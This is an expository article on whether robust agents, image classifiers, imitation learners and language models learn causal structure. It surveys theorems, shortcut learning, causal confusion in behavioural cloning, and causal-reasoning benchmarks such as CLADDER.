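The optimist's argument is weaker, because it depends on robustness to the full set of shifts. That set includes all mixtures of local interventions, which can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables, including variables the agent cannot observe. Richens and Everitt illustrate the requirement with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To sort these patients by risk without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. But even a good doctor copes with only some changes of this kind. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer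 shifts requires partial causal knowledge, which is plausible, but they did not prove it.

### Encoded in behaviour, or represented inside?

The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that the paper's theorems concern only behaviour. They show that an outsider with the right questions could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain a separate component that stores or uses that model, although the term "world models" in the paper's title suggests something inside the agent that it consults when deciding. The post compares this with a classical result in decision theory that if a person's bets satisfy certain axioms, one can reconstruct a utility function from them, even if the person never calculates utilities.

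This objection is correct, and it matters to an engineer who wants to find and edit the causal model inside a network, because the theorem does not help with that. It matters less for predicting errors, where behaviour is enough, since a system that always acts as if it had the right causal model will not make the ice-cream seller's mistake.

Another objection in the post is that it is unnatural to give the agent the intervention as an input, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. This defends the theorem's logic, but the low regret that the theorem assumes is harder to achieve in practice when the shift is unknown. A system that has to infer the shift from a few observations will often infer it wrongly, and its regret will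 then be too high for the theorem to apply.

### Agents whose decisions change the world

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment suits classification but excludes driving, robotics and most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result without this assumption. Their version covers only optimal policies, and the observer must already know the utility function and which variables directly surround the decision in the graph. Their earlier short paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), works through a small case in which the agent's best decision switches at q = 5/7, which gives the outcome a probability of 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. (The paper describes the utility as "D AND Y", but its arithmetic requires an agent that scores by matching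 Y.)

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different approach. They replaced the wide set of shifts with a wide set of goals. Their agent acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states, which it observes fully, and from any state it is possible to reach any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. (This δ is a proportion, unlike the regret above.)

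The world model in this theorem is the list of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 70% of the time. An observer offers it a choice of two goals: press a green button and then make 100 attempts of which at most k succeed, or press a red button and then make 100 attempts of which more than k succeed. A competent robot presses the button with the better odds. As k rises from 0 to 100, it will switch from red to green at around 70, and the switching point reveals the probability. For a deterministic policy, the error in the reconstructed probability P is at most

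√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must encode the probability to within about 0.065 if it can handle depth 1,001. So an agent that is competent at long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that the policies of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Rare transitions can also be poorly modelled, since an error of 0.02 is large relative to a probability of 0.01.

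Two papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions and to environments they observe only in part. Acting at random therefore doesn't remove an agent's need for a world model, although the guarantee for random policies is weaker and requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

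Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee on every goal with an average over a set of test tasks, which is closer to how developers evaluate real systems. The argument uses yes-or-no bets about what will follow from an action. If an agent places the wrong bet with probability w, and the right bet wins with probability ½ + m, its proportional loss is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

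An agent with an average loss of 5% can bet wrongly at most 5.6% of the time when the right bet wins 90% of the time, but up to 27.5% of the time when the right bet wins only 55% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most clear cases right, but it may still get many cases close to a coin toss wrong. Nayebi derives a requirement for memory in the same way. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that cannot tell them apart must lose on at least one of them.

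These results are causal in a limited sense. If choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, the transition probabilities describe interventions. Nayebi shows that they do not generally determine counterfactuals, or the causal relations among things that happen at the same moment. An agent could know how each of its actions changes tomorrow's weather and clothing, yet be unable to tell from its transition probabilities whether sun causes shorts or shorts cause sun on any given day. Nayebi also stresses that the test tasks determine which knowledge is necessary. An agent can perform well on average without making distinctions that none of the tasks depends on, so it may rely on a shortcut wherever the tests never separate that shortcut from the real cause.

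### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The theorems describe agents that succeed across many shifts or goals, but most networks train on a narrower task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network learns from one such task. They chose planetary motion because Kepler, in the seventeenth century, could predict the orbits well by describing their shape, before Newton explained them with a law of force that also applied to other problems.

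Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the units used to represent the coordinates. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems that were not in the training data.

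Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn when a few examples leave the answer open. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of bodies determine their later motion. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should easily learn new tasks that depend on them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks of this kind. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

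The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it on 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered the correct law every time.

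That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass directly and the network was given only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit around a far heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so the positions may provide little information about it. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

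The orbit results do not contradict the theorems. The network had one task, and its new solar systems came from the same simulator as the old ones. It never had to predict what would happen if a planet's mass doubled or a rocket pushed the planet off course, so nothing in its training required it to learn a law of force. The experiment shows that a network can predict nearly perfectly, even on new cases, while modelling the mechanism poorly, if all the cases come from the same source.

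Vafa and colleagues report that earlier researchers did recover Newton's law of gravitation with a neural network, after building his laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also looks to inductive biases to explain why the transformer failed.

Results from the board game Othello were more mixed. Richens and Everitt had cited an earlier experiment in which a network trained only on lists of moves developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match, which is evidence of something like a causal model. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello games and found that about 90% of their top predictions were legal moves, but that the networks did not reliably use the state of the board when learning new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to draw the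 board, the drawings often contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves, so the networks had kept enough information about the board for the task they were trained on. Networks that scored better on the test of inductive bias also did better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

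## Do image classifiers and imitating agents rely on the wrong cues?

The network that predicted orbits did not need to learn a law of force because all its cases came from one simulator. Many image classifiers are in a similar position, because developers usually collect one large set of labelled photographs, train the network on a random portion and test it on the rest. If a cue accompanies the label throughout the collection, a network that relies on that cue will pass the test.

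Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called reliance on the wrong cues "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sorted the rules a network might learn by which pictures each rule works on. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. The rule the developers intended works on all three kinds of picture.

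Their smallest example is a network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Most people would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right cue. The shortcut also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere in the image, could not have taken it.

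Ordinary photographs also contain plenty of misleading cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Animals also rely on the wrong cues. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues also count texture as a shortcut, because a standard network labels a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Their definition depends on where a rule fails, so it covers both this case and the use of grass to recognise cows. Only the grass is a clear case of causal confusion, because a field has no part in making an animal a cow. By contrast, fur is a real property of cats, and the network's mistake is to ignore their other properties.

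### Averages that hide the failures

Shortcuts in medical images attracted particular concern. In 2018 Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues recount that it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to help predict the disease.

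As an invented example, suppose 40% of the scans from one hospital and 5% of those from another show pneumonia, and each hospital supplies the same number of scans. A network that reads only the token identifying the hospital would rate every patient at the first hospital as higher risk. Given one sick and one healthy patient at random, it would rank the sick one higher about 75% of the time, with ties broken at random, but it would do no better than chance if both patients came from the same hospital.

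DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021. Networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on markers and other image features unrelated to the disease.

A test called Waterbirds measures this kind of failure. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and in the training set they put most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. They measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background, and the lowest is called the worst-group accuracy. Networks trained in the ordinary way did well on average but much worse on the rare combinations.

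A high average accuracy can easily hide a network's reliance on the background. If 95% of test pictures have the usual background and the network classifies 99% of those correctly, it can classify only 60% of the rest correctly and still average 97%. A developer who looked only at the average would have little reason to investigate.

### Features that a network learns and then neglects

In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence that networks that make these errors have still learned what a waterbird looks like. A classifier's earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and its last layer adds those features up with different weights to choose a label. Kirichenko's team retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the type of bird. This restored much of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers must already have been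 picking out the birds' features, and the last layer had given them too little weight.

By contrast, networks trained on the stacked pictures of Shah and colleagues learned nothing usable from the vehicles. The training data may explain the difference. The digit in the stacked pictures always indicated the correct label, so a network that used it had no errors left to correct. In Waterbirds the background sometimes indicates the wrong label, and the network has to learn something about the birds to reduce those errors.

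Last-layer retraining takes little compute, but someone has to know which cue is misleading and collect pictures in which the correlation doesn't hold, because the network can't learn from the original data that the background should count for less.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 that training on data from several environments could show which cues to rely on. Their method looks for features for which the best predictor is the same in every environment. In the ice-cream example, it would reject shorts because their link with sales differs between the two towns. It would keep sun, whose link with sales is the same in both, if the data recorded the weather.

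In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind with ordinary training, tuning each with the same care. Ordinary training did about as well, but this doesn't show that it finds causes. With only a few environments, many misleading cues will be stable across all of them by accident, and a method that selects stable cues will keep them.

All these experiments used networks from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since trained larger ones on far more images. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would be enough, since systematic biases survive when a data set grows by orders of magnitude. With ten times as many photographs of cows, most will still show cows in fields. But the larger data set will also contain more photographs of cows on beaches, and the experiment with the last layer suggests that a network can use them.

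### Braking because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a network learns to act by copying an expert. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network receives what the expert saw and learns to predict what the expert did.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but on the road only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on.

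The brake light is a good cue because braking lasts for a while. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the camera takes 20 frames a second. The rule "brake if the light was on in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. That is two frames in 1,200, so the rule agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time. But a car that follows the rule will never start to brake, because its light only comes on once it is braking.

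*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts this in Pearl's notation. P(Brake=1 | BrakeLight=1) is very high, but

P(Brake=1 | do(BrakeLight=1)) = P(Brake=1),

because switching on the bulb does not make anybody brake. The light goes with the driver's next action because the same hazard lies behind both. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats that hazard as the confounder, and notes that researchers also call the mistake "latching", since the imitator latches onto its own recent actions.

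Causal confusion does more damage in an imitating agent than in a classifier, whose mistake about a cow has no effect on the next photograph. Once a driving network takes over from the human driver, its own actions affect the frames it sees, so the light is no longer linked to good driving.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some networks an extra input that showed the expert's previous action, in the games as a small number on the screen. The extra information made the networks worse. They needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In the table-tennis game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately and still played worse.

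An earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator shows the same pattern without an artificial cue. One network received the car's recent path as well as the current view from above.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

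The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in collisions is less certain than it looks. Still, the network that predicted better drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked the worse driver.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion subsets. They let the network act with different subsets, recorded the total reward each time, and fitted a simple model of which inputs helped. In the two control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to find the inputs that had influenced the expert. They got the missing information by letting the network act, as the hierarchy theorem would lead one to expect. They tested the method only on fairly simple tasks.

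Networks that learn what to aim for can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which a network learned a reward function for three robot tasks from people's comparisons between pairs of attempts. The network relied on the wrong cues even when trained on many comparisons.

### Six irrelevant cubes

More recent imitators use much better network designs, but they can still break down when something irrelevant changes. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to control a simulated two-armed robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other, while six other cubes lay on the table. The robot succeeded 89% of the time, but only 23% of the time when the researchers removed the six other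 cubes, which ought to have made the task easier.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation between the cubes and the robot's task. But the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, and something that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The network may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or the changed picture may have disrupted its features. Either way, the network relied on things that should not matter, but this is a weaker example of causal confusion than the brake light.

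They then applied de Haan and colleagues' repair to this network, searching over subsets of its image features. The robot's success rate on the empty table rose to 82% according to the paper's tables, or 88% according to its text. More varied demonstrations worked even better. When the demonstrations had one to six extra cubes, with each number equally common and the colours and positions varied, the robot succeeded 91% of the time on the empty table, which it had still never seen. When they always had six extra cubes and only the colours and positions varied, it succeeded 34% of the time. The right kind of variety in the data can therefore substitute for a causal method, but the researchers knew which kind they needed because they had designed the test.

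Another remedy uses the expert's gaze. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They trained networks to match people's actions while keeping the networks' internal activity concentrated on the parts of the image where people had looked. A driver watching for pedestrians rarely stares at the dashboard, so gaze helps to separate the causes of an action from cues that merely accompany it.

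Earlier methods tried to spread the network's attention instead. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) pushed networks to use all the objects in a scene evenly, which improved on plain cloning in both Atari games and simulated driving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that their method's gain over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving. Their theory assumes that experts never look at irrelevant things, which they accept is sometimes false. The improvement still suggests that the recorded actions left out useful information about why the experts acted.

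### Does scale reduce causal confusion?

Most of these experiments used small networks and limited data. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues studied larger networks trained on more data. Experienced players recorded over 8,300 hours of play in more than 40 video games, mostly three-dimensional ones such as Doom and Need for Speed. At 20 frames a second, the recordings contained over 650 million screen images, each paired with the player's keyboard and mouse actions. The researchers trained transformers with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next action. They released the data, the code and the trained models.

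The networks also received the player's previous actions, the input that caused so much trouble in the 2019 experiments. Yue and colleagues included it because it made the networks' play look more human. For example, the networks would hold a direction for several seconds. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced causal confusion in early versions trained on little data.

They began with a toy version of the braking problem. A small network received five inputs: whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The training data came from a perfect driver, who braked exactly when there was an obstacle. Obstacles lasted for several steps, so the light was a good cue too. The researchers measured

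c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on),

which is large when the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. Every network with at least one non-linear layer approached the right solution, and deeper ones got there faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the task. (This is odd. With the usual loss, a single linear layer has no false minimum to get stuck in, so the failure probably reflects the learning rate or the length of training.)

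For the large networks, no such measure was available, because nobody can list every cause of a player's decision. Yue and colleagues instead measured how much a network's predictions depended on the images. They replaced some frames at random with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the history of actions unchanged, and calculated

KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) ),

where f gives the network's probabilities for the next action, o is the original images, õ the altered ones and a the past actions. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A network that just repeated the last action would score zero. Yue and colleagues added these values up and called the total the causality score.

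The score generally rose with the size of the network and the amount of data. Accuracy on held-out play also improved, following a smooth power law in the number of training frames. The researchers concluded that scaling up data and networks "may be" one approach to causal problems in behavioural cloning. On the project's website, Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling scale a "practical, robust solution".

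The evidence supports the cautious version. The score detects one mistake, copying past actions while ignoring the screen, but it doesn't show whether a network relies on the right part of the screen. A network that kept firing whenever it saw the flash of its own gun would score well, even though the flash is an effect of firing, just as the brake light is an effect of braking. A network that turned left at every brown wall would also score well. A network with more confident predictions may also score higher simply because its probabilities have further to move.

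Yue and colleagues report two results that fit this interpretation. The score kept rising after networks had begun to overfit and their predictions on new data were getting worse. At some points in training, the network with 600 million parameters also scored higher when trained on 30 million frames than on 500 million. They therefore compared networks at the point where each predicted held-out play best. Even then, the pattern did not hold for the smallest data set, which had 30 million frames.

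It is also hard to say which kind of scale produced the rise, because the toy task was about depth and the larger networks were not always deeper.

| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per lap in a hovercraft game | Hits scored minus hits taken in a shooting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

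The two deeper networks finished their laps fastest, whatever their size, while the largest network was clearly best at shooting. The results are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little. The evaluators also preferred the largest network in blind comparisons of recorded play, but they were the researchers themselves.

A test from the same project suggests a problem that scale had not solved. In a maze in the game Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The largest network pressed all three in about 20% of attempts, and in about 80% when given the written instruction to press the red button, though there were only five attempts of each kind. A player who knew that the buttons opened the door would not need the instruction. The network may not have learned this because players often press a button in passing while they turn, so a network that skips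 the press still predicts nearly every action correctly.

The networks played worse than their test scores suggested, partly because the training software and the playing software shrank the images with slightly different methods. People could not see the difference. Geirhos and colleagues had warned in 2020 about cues almost invisible to the human eye, and these networks were evidently still sensitive to such fine detail after training on hundreds of millions of frames. Matching the two methods and training on randomly altered images reduced the gap between test scores and play.

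The toy task also leaves out the hardest part of the scaling argument. The obstacle is always visible and always predicts braking correctly, while the light is sometimes wrong, so a network that keeps reducing its prediction error will end up using the obstacle. Video games are similar in that the screen shows most of what the player knew. Scale is most likely to help under these conditions because the correct cue is also the most accurate one.

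### When the expert knows something the imitator cannot see

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested imitators that lacked some of the expert's information. In one task, a four-legged robot called an ant had to walk through a windy maze. The expert knew which way the robot was facing. The imitator instead had a compass whose reading depended on both the robot's direction and the wind. During training, the compass helped predict which way the expert would turn. The researchers then changed the wind. In a second task, a human-like robot walked through a maze during earth tremors, with a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

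They compared ordinary imitation methods with versions that used a causal diagram to decide which inputs were safe. The diagram ruled out the compass and the vibration sensor. The success rates after the change, in per cent, were:

| Task | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Best causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
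| Human-like robot, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Human-like robot, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Three other ordinary methods had no higher success rates than cloning, although all three learn partly from their own attempts in the simulator. The last row is weak evidence, since even the expert nearly always failed there. The causal versions also received a short history of recent steps, which the ordinary versions apparently did not. But when the wind was the same as in training, both kinds did about equally well, and the ordinary versions sometimes did better, so the misleading sensor probably caused most of the gap.

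No test under the training conditions would have revealed the problem, because the compass was a useful cue under those conditions. More demonstrations in the same wind would only have confirmed that it was useful. Tagor and colleagues designed the environments to produce this failure, so the near-zero scores do not show how often real robots would fail this way. Their remedy also requires someone to supply the causal diagram, which is easy for a person who understands that wind disturbs a compass but would be harder for many other tasks.

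### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A hidden cause creates another problem when a network chooses a long series of actions and reads its own earlier choices as part of the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A network trained on recordings of the expert will correctly predict a prize whenever the expert opens a box.

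Now let the network choose. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in all its data, whoever opened a box found the prize in it. Having picked box 1, it therefore predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. Writing θ for the location of the prize, a for the chosen box and o for what is inside, the network calculates

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a),

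when it should calculate

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ).

An expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, because the expert knew. The imitating network's own choice isn't evidence, and treating it as evidence is the same mistake the ice-cream seller made with the weights. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting false belief a self-delusion.

Bad results may not correct it. Suppose there are two slot machines, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and experts who know the better machine choose it 90% of the time. The network plays the first machine and loses. It should now believe with probability 0.40 that this is the better machine. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, it arrives at

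(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

If the network plays the same machine again and loses again, the correct figure drops to 0.31, but the network's figure rises to 0.97. The network treats each of its choices as expert evidence in favour of the machine, and this outweighs the evidence from the losses.

Ortega and colleagues propose that a network should treat its past actions as interventions and only their results as evidence. They show that it then learns from experience and, under broad conditions, comes to act like the expert. But calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowledge of the causal structure, including the fact that the expert had information the network lacks. The delusion disappears if the network has all the information that guided the expert, and it matters less if the network's observations are rich enough to reveal that information.

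They wrote about transformers and other sequence models, which also underlie chatbots. Their opening example is an imagined fast-food assistant. When a customer asks what is on the menu, the assistant guesses cheeseburgers. Its guess is now part of the conversation, and in the training data a sentence like that usually came from someone who had seen the menu.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reproduced the effect in a trained network, using a game about opening a padlock. The demonstrations came from players who knew the code and always entered it correctly on the first try. Part of the code was the same every time and the rest was random. The network learned to enter the fixed part, guessed the rest, and then assigned a high probability to having opened the lock. Fine-tuning it on its own attempts, in which the guesses were often wrong, reduced this false confidence.

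## Can language models reason about cause and effect?

The network in the padlock game learned only from recordings of players. Large language models learn from a much wider record, including textbooks, news reports and accounts of experiments. Such a model can explain that air gets colder with altitude without having seen any thermometer readings. Researchers have tested these models on causal facts, calculations from a given causal graph, working out such a graph, and giving advice. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

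### Naming the cause in a pair

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could pick the cause in a standard collection of paired variables, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Earlier methods looked for statistical signs of the cause in each pair's measurements, but the language models received only the variables' names. GPT-4 picked the right cause about 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

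This is a test of causal knowledge. Measurements of two variables generally don't show which one causes the other, but a model given their names can use what people have already written about them. That helps a scientist working with familiar variables, but it is much less useful for a pair that nobody has studied. The collection had also been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-4's training data.

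In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation for successes of this kind. They argue that language models can get round the causal hierarchy theorem because their training text already contains causal assumptions. Language models learn how altitude affects temperature as a person might from reading an encyclopedia, rather than by fitting a statistical model to readings from many towns.

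Their main example is a published correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates. National wealth probably drives both. In a simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins. It eats a lot of chocolate if the first coin (wealth) and the second are both heads, and it has many laureates if the first and third are both heads. Then

P(laureates | chocolate) = 0.5, but P(laureates | do(chocolate)) = 0.25,

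because a country that eats a lot of chocolate must be wealthy, while a country that someone supplies with chocolate need not be. Figures on chocolate and laureates alone do not reveal the 0.25. Now suppose that a learner also has a library in which every document states that wealth causes both. By learning to predict the documents, it learns the graph, and the graph implies that the answer is simply the overall share of countries with many laureates, which is 0.25.

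Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the relevant fact was in the training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They therefore call the models "causal parrots". They accept that checking the conjecture against the training text is probably infeasible, so they tested only how well models answered.

Twenty of their questions concerned chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered 100% correctly. GPT-3 also reached 100% after seeing a few worked examples, though the researchers point out that it may have only copied their pattern. Another set included six questions about imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have seen the chain questions in training, because they had already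 put an early version of the paper online, but they give no such warning about the questions on imaginary things. GPT-4 could not have relied on facts about things that don't exist, so it must have learned at least a general rule about chains.

Learning about causes from text can also bias a model. Zhao and colleagues describe tests from 2023 in which GPT models often reported a causal link between events that had none. This may be because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely record that two events are unconnected. But models in the Qwen family often made the opposite mistake, answering that a passage gave too little information when it gave enough.

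### From correlations to a graph

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of more than 200,000 generated questions in which the variable names give no hints. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The solver has to decide whether the relation follows, meaning that it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

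For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no other variables. Does A directly cause C? If C caused both A and B, they would be correlated. They would also be correlated if A caused C and C caused B. The only graph left is A → C ← B, so the answer is yes. (This relies on the faithfulness assumption.)

Suppose that A and B are correlated, but become independent once C is known. Three causal graphs fit this pattern: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C only in the first, so we can't infer from the pattern that A causes C.

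In the original tests, seventeen language models did little better than chance. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) then split the task into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once others are known. Next it identifies patterns like A → C ← B, which fix the direction of some links, and derives any other directions that follow.

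The researchers asked the models for one step at a time and included the earlier answers in each new prompt. All five models improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The models could evidently carry out many of the steps. But the researchers supplied the method, and finding it is a large part of what the test was meant to measure.

Corr2Cause tests a simplified form of causal discovery, in which the model is told which variables are independent. An analyst with real data would first have to judge this from a limited sample.

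### How a CLADDER question works

CLADDER, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests reasoning from a graph that the question supplies. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program chooses a graph of yes-or-no variables and a query, calculates the answer, and uses templates to turn everything into ordinary English. The solver must recover the causal structure from the English and then apply the right formula.

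Here is an invented question in the same form. Sun affects both shorts and ice cream, shorts also affect ice cream, and half of all days are sunny. The chance that a person buys ice cream is:

| | Without shorts | With shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Dull day | 25% | 35% |
| Sunny day | 90% | 70% |

Does wearing shorts increase the chance of buying ice cream? The adjustment formula gives

with shorts: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.525,

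without shorts: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.575,

so the answer is no. Someone who looked only at the first two figures, 25% and 35%, would answer yes.

Clarke and colleagues found that the first two figures nearly always give the right answer to CLADDER's questions about the effects of actions, even when a question lists seven. Questions like the invented one must therefore be rare in CLADDER. Comparing two figures is the correct method, rather than a trick, when the supposed cause and the outcome have no common cause.

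### What a random forest can do

Clarke and colleagues tested how well a solver could do using surface patterns. They generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions of ten kinds and trained a random forest on them, which is a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. The forest never received the causal graph. Its inputs were features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases like "increase" or "instead of" appeared. It answered 87% of held-out questions correctly.

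Language models have improved steadily on the same questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-4 scored 71%, well below recent reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The totals hide large differences between kinds of question (accuracy in per cent):

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
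| All ten kinds | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| What to adjust for | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

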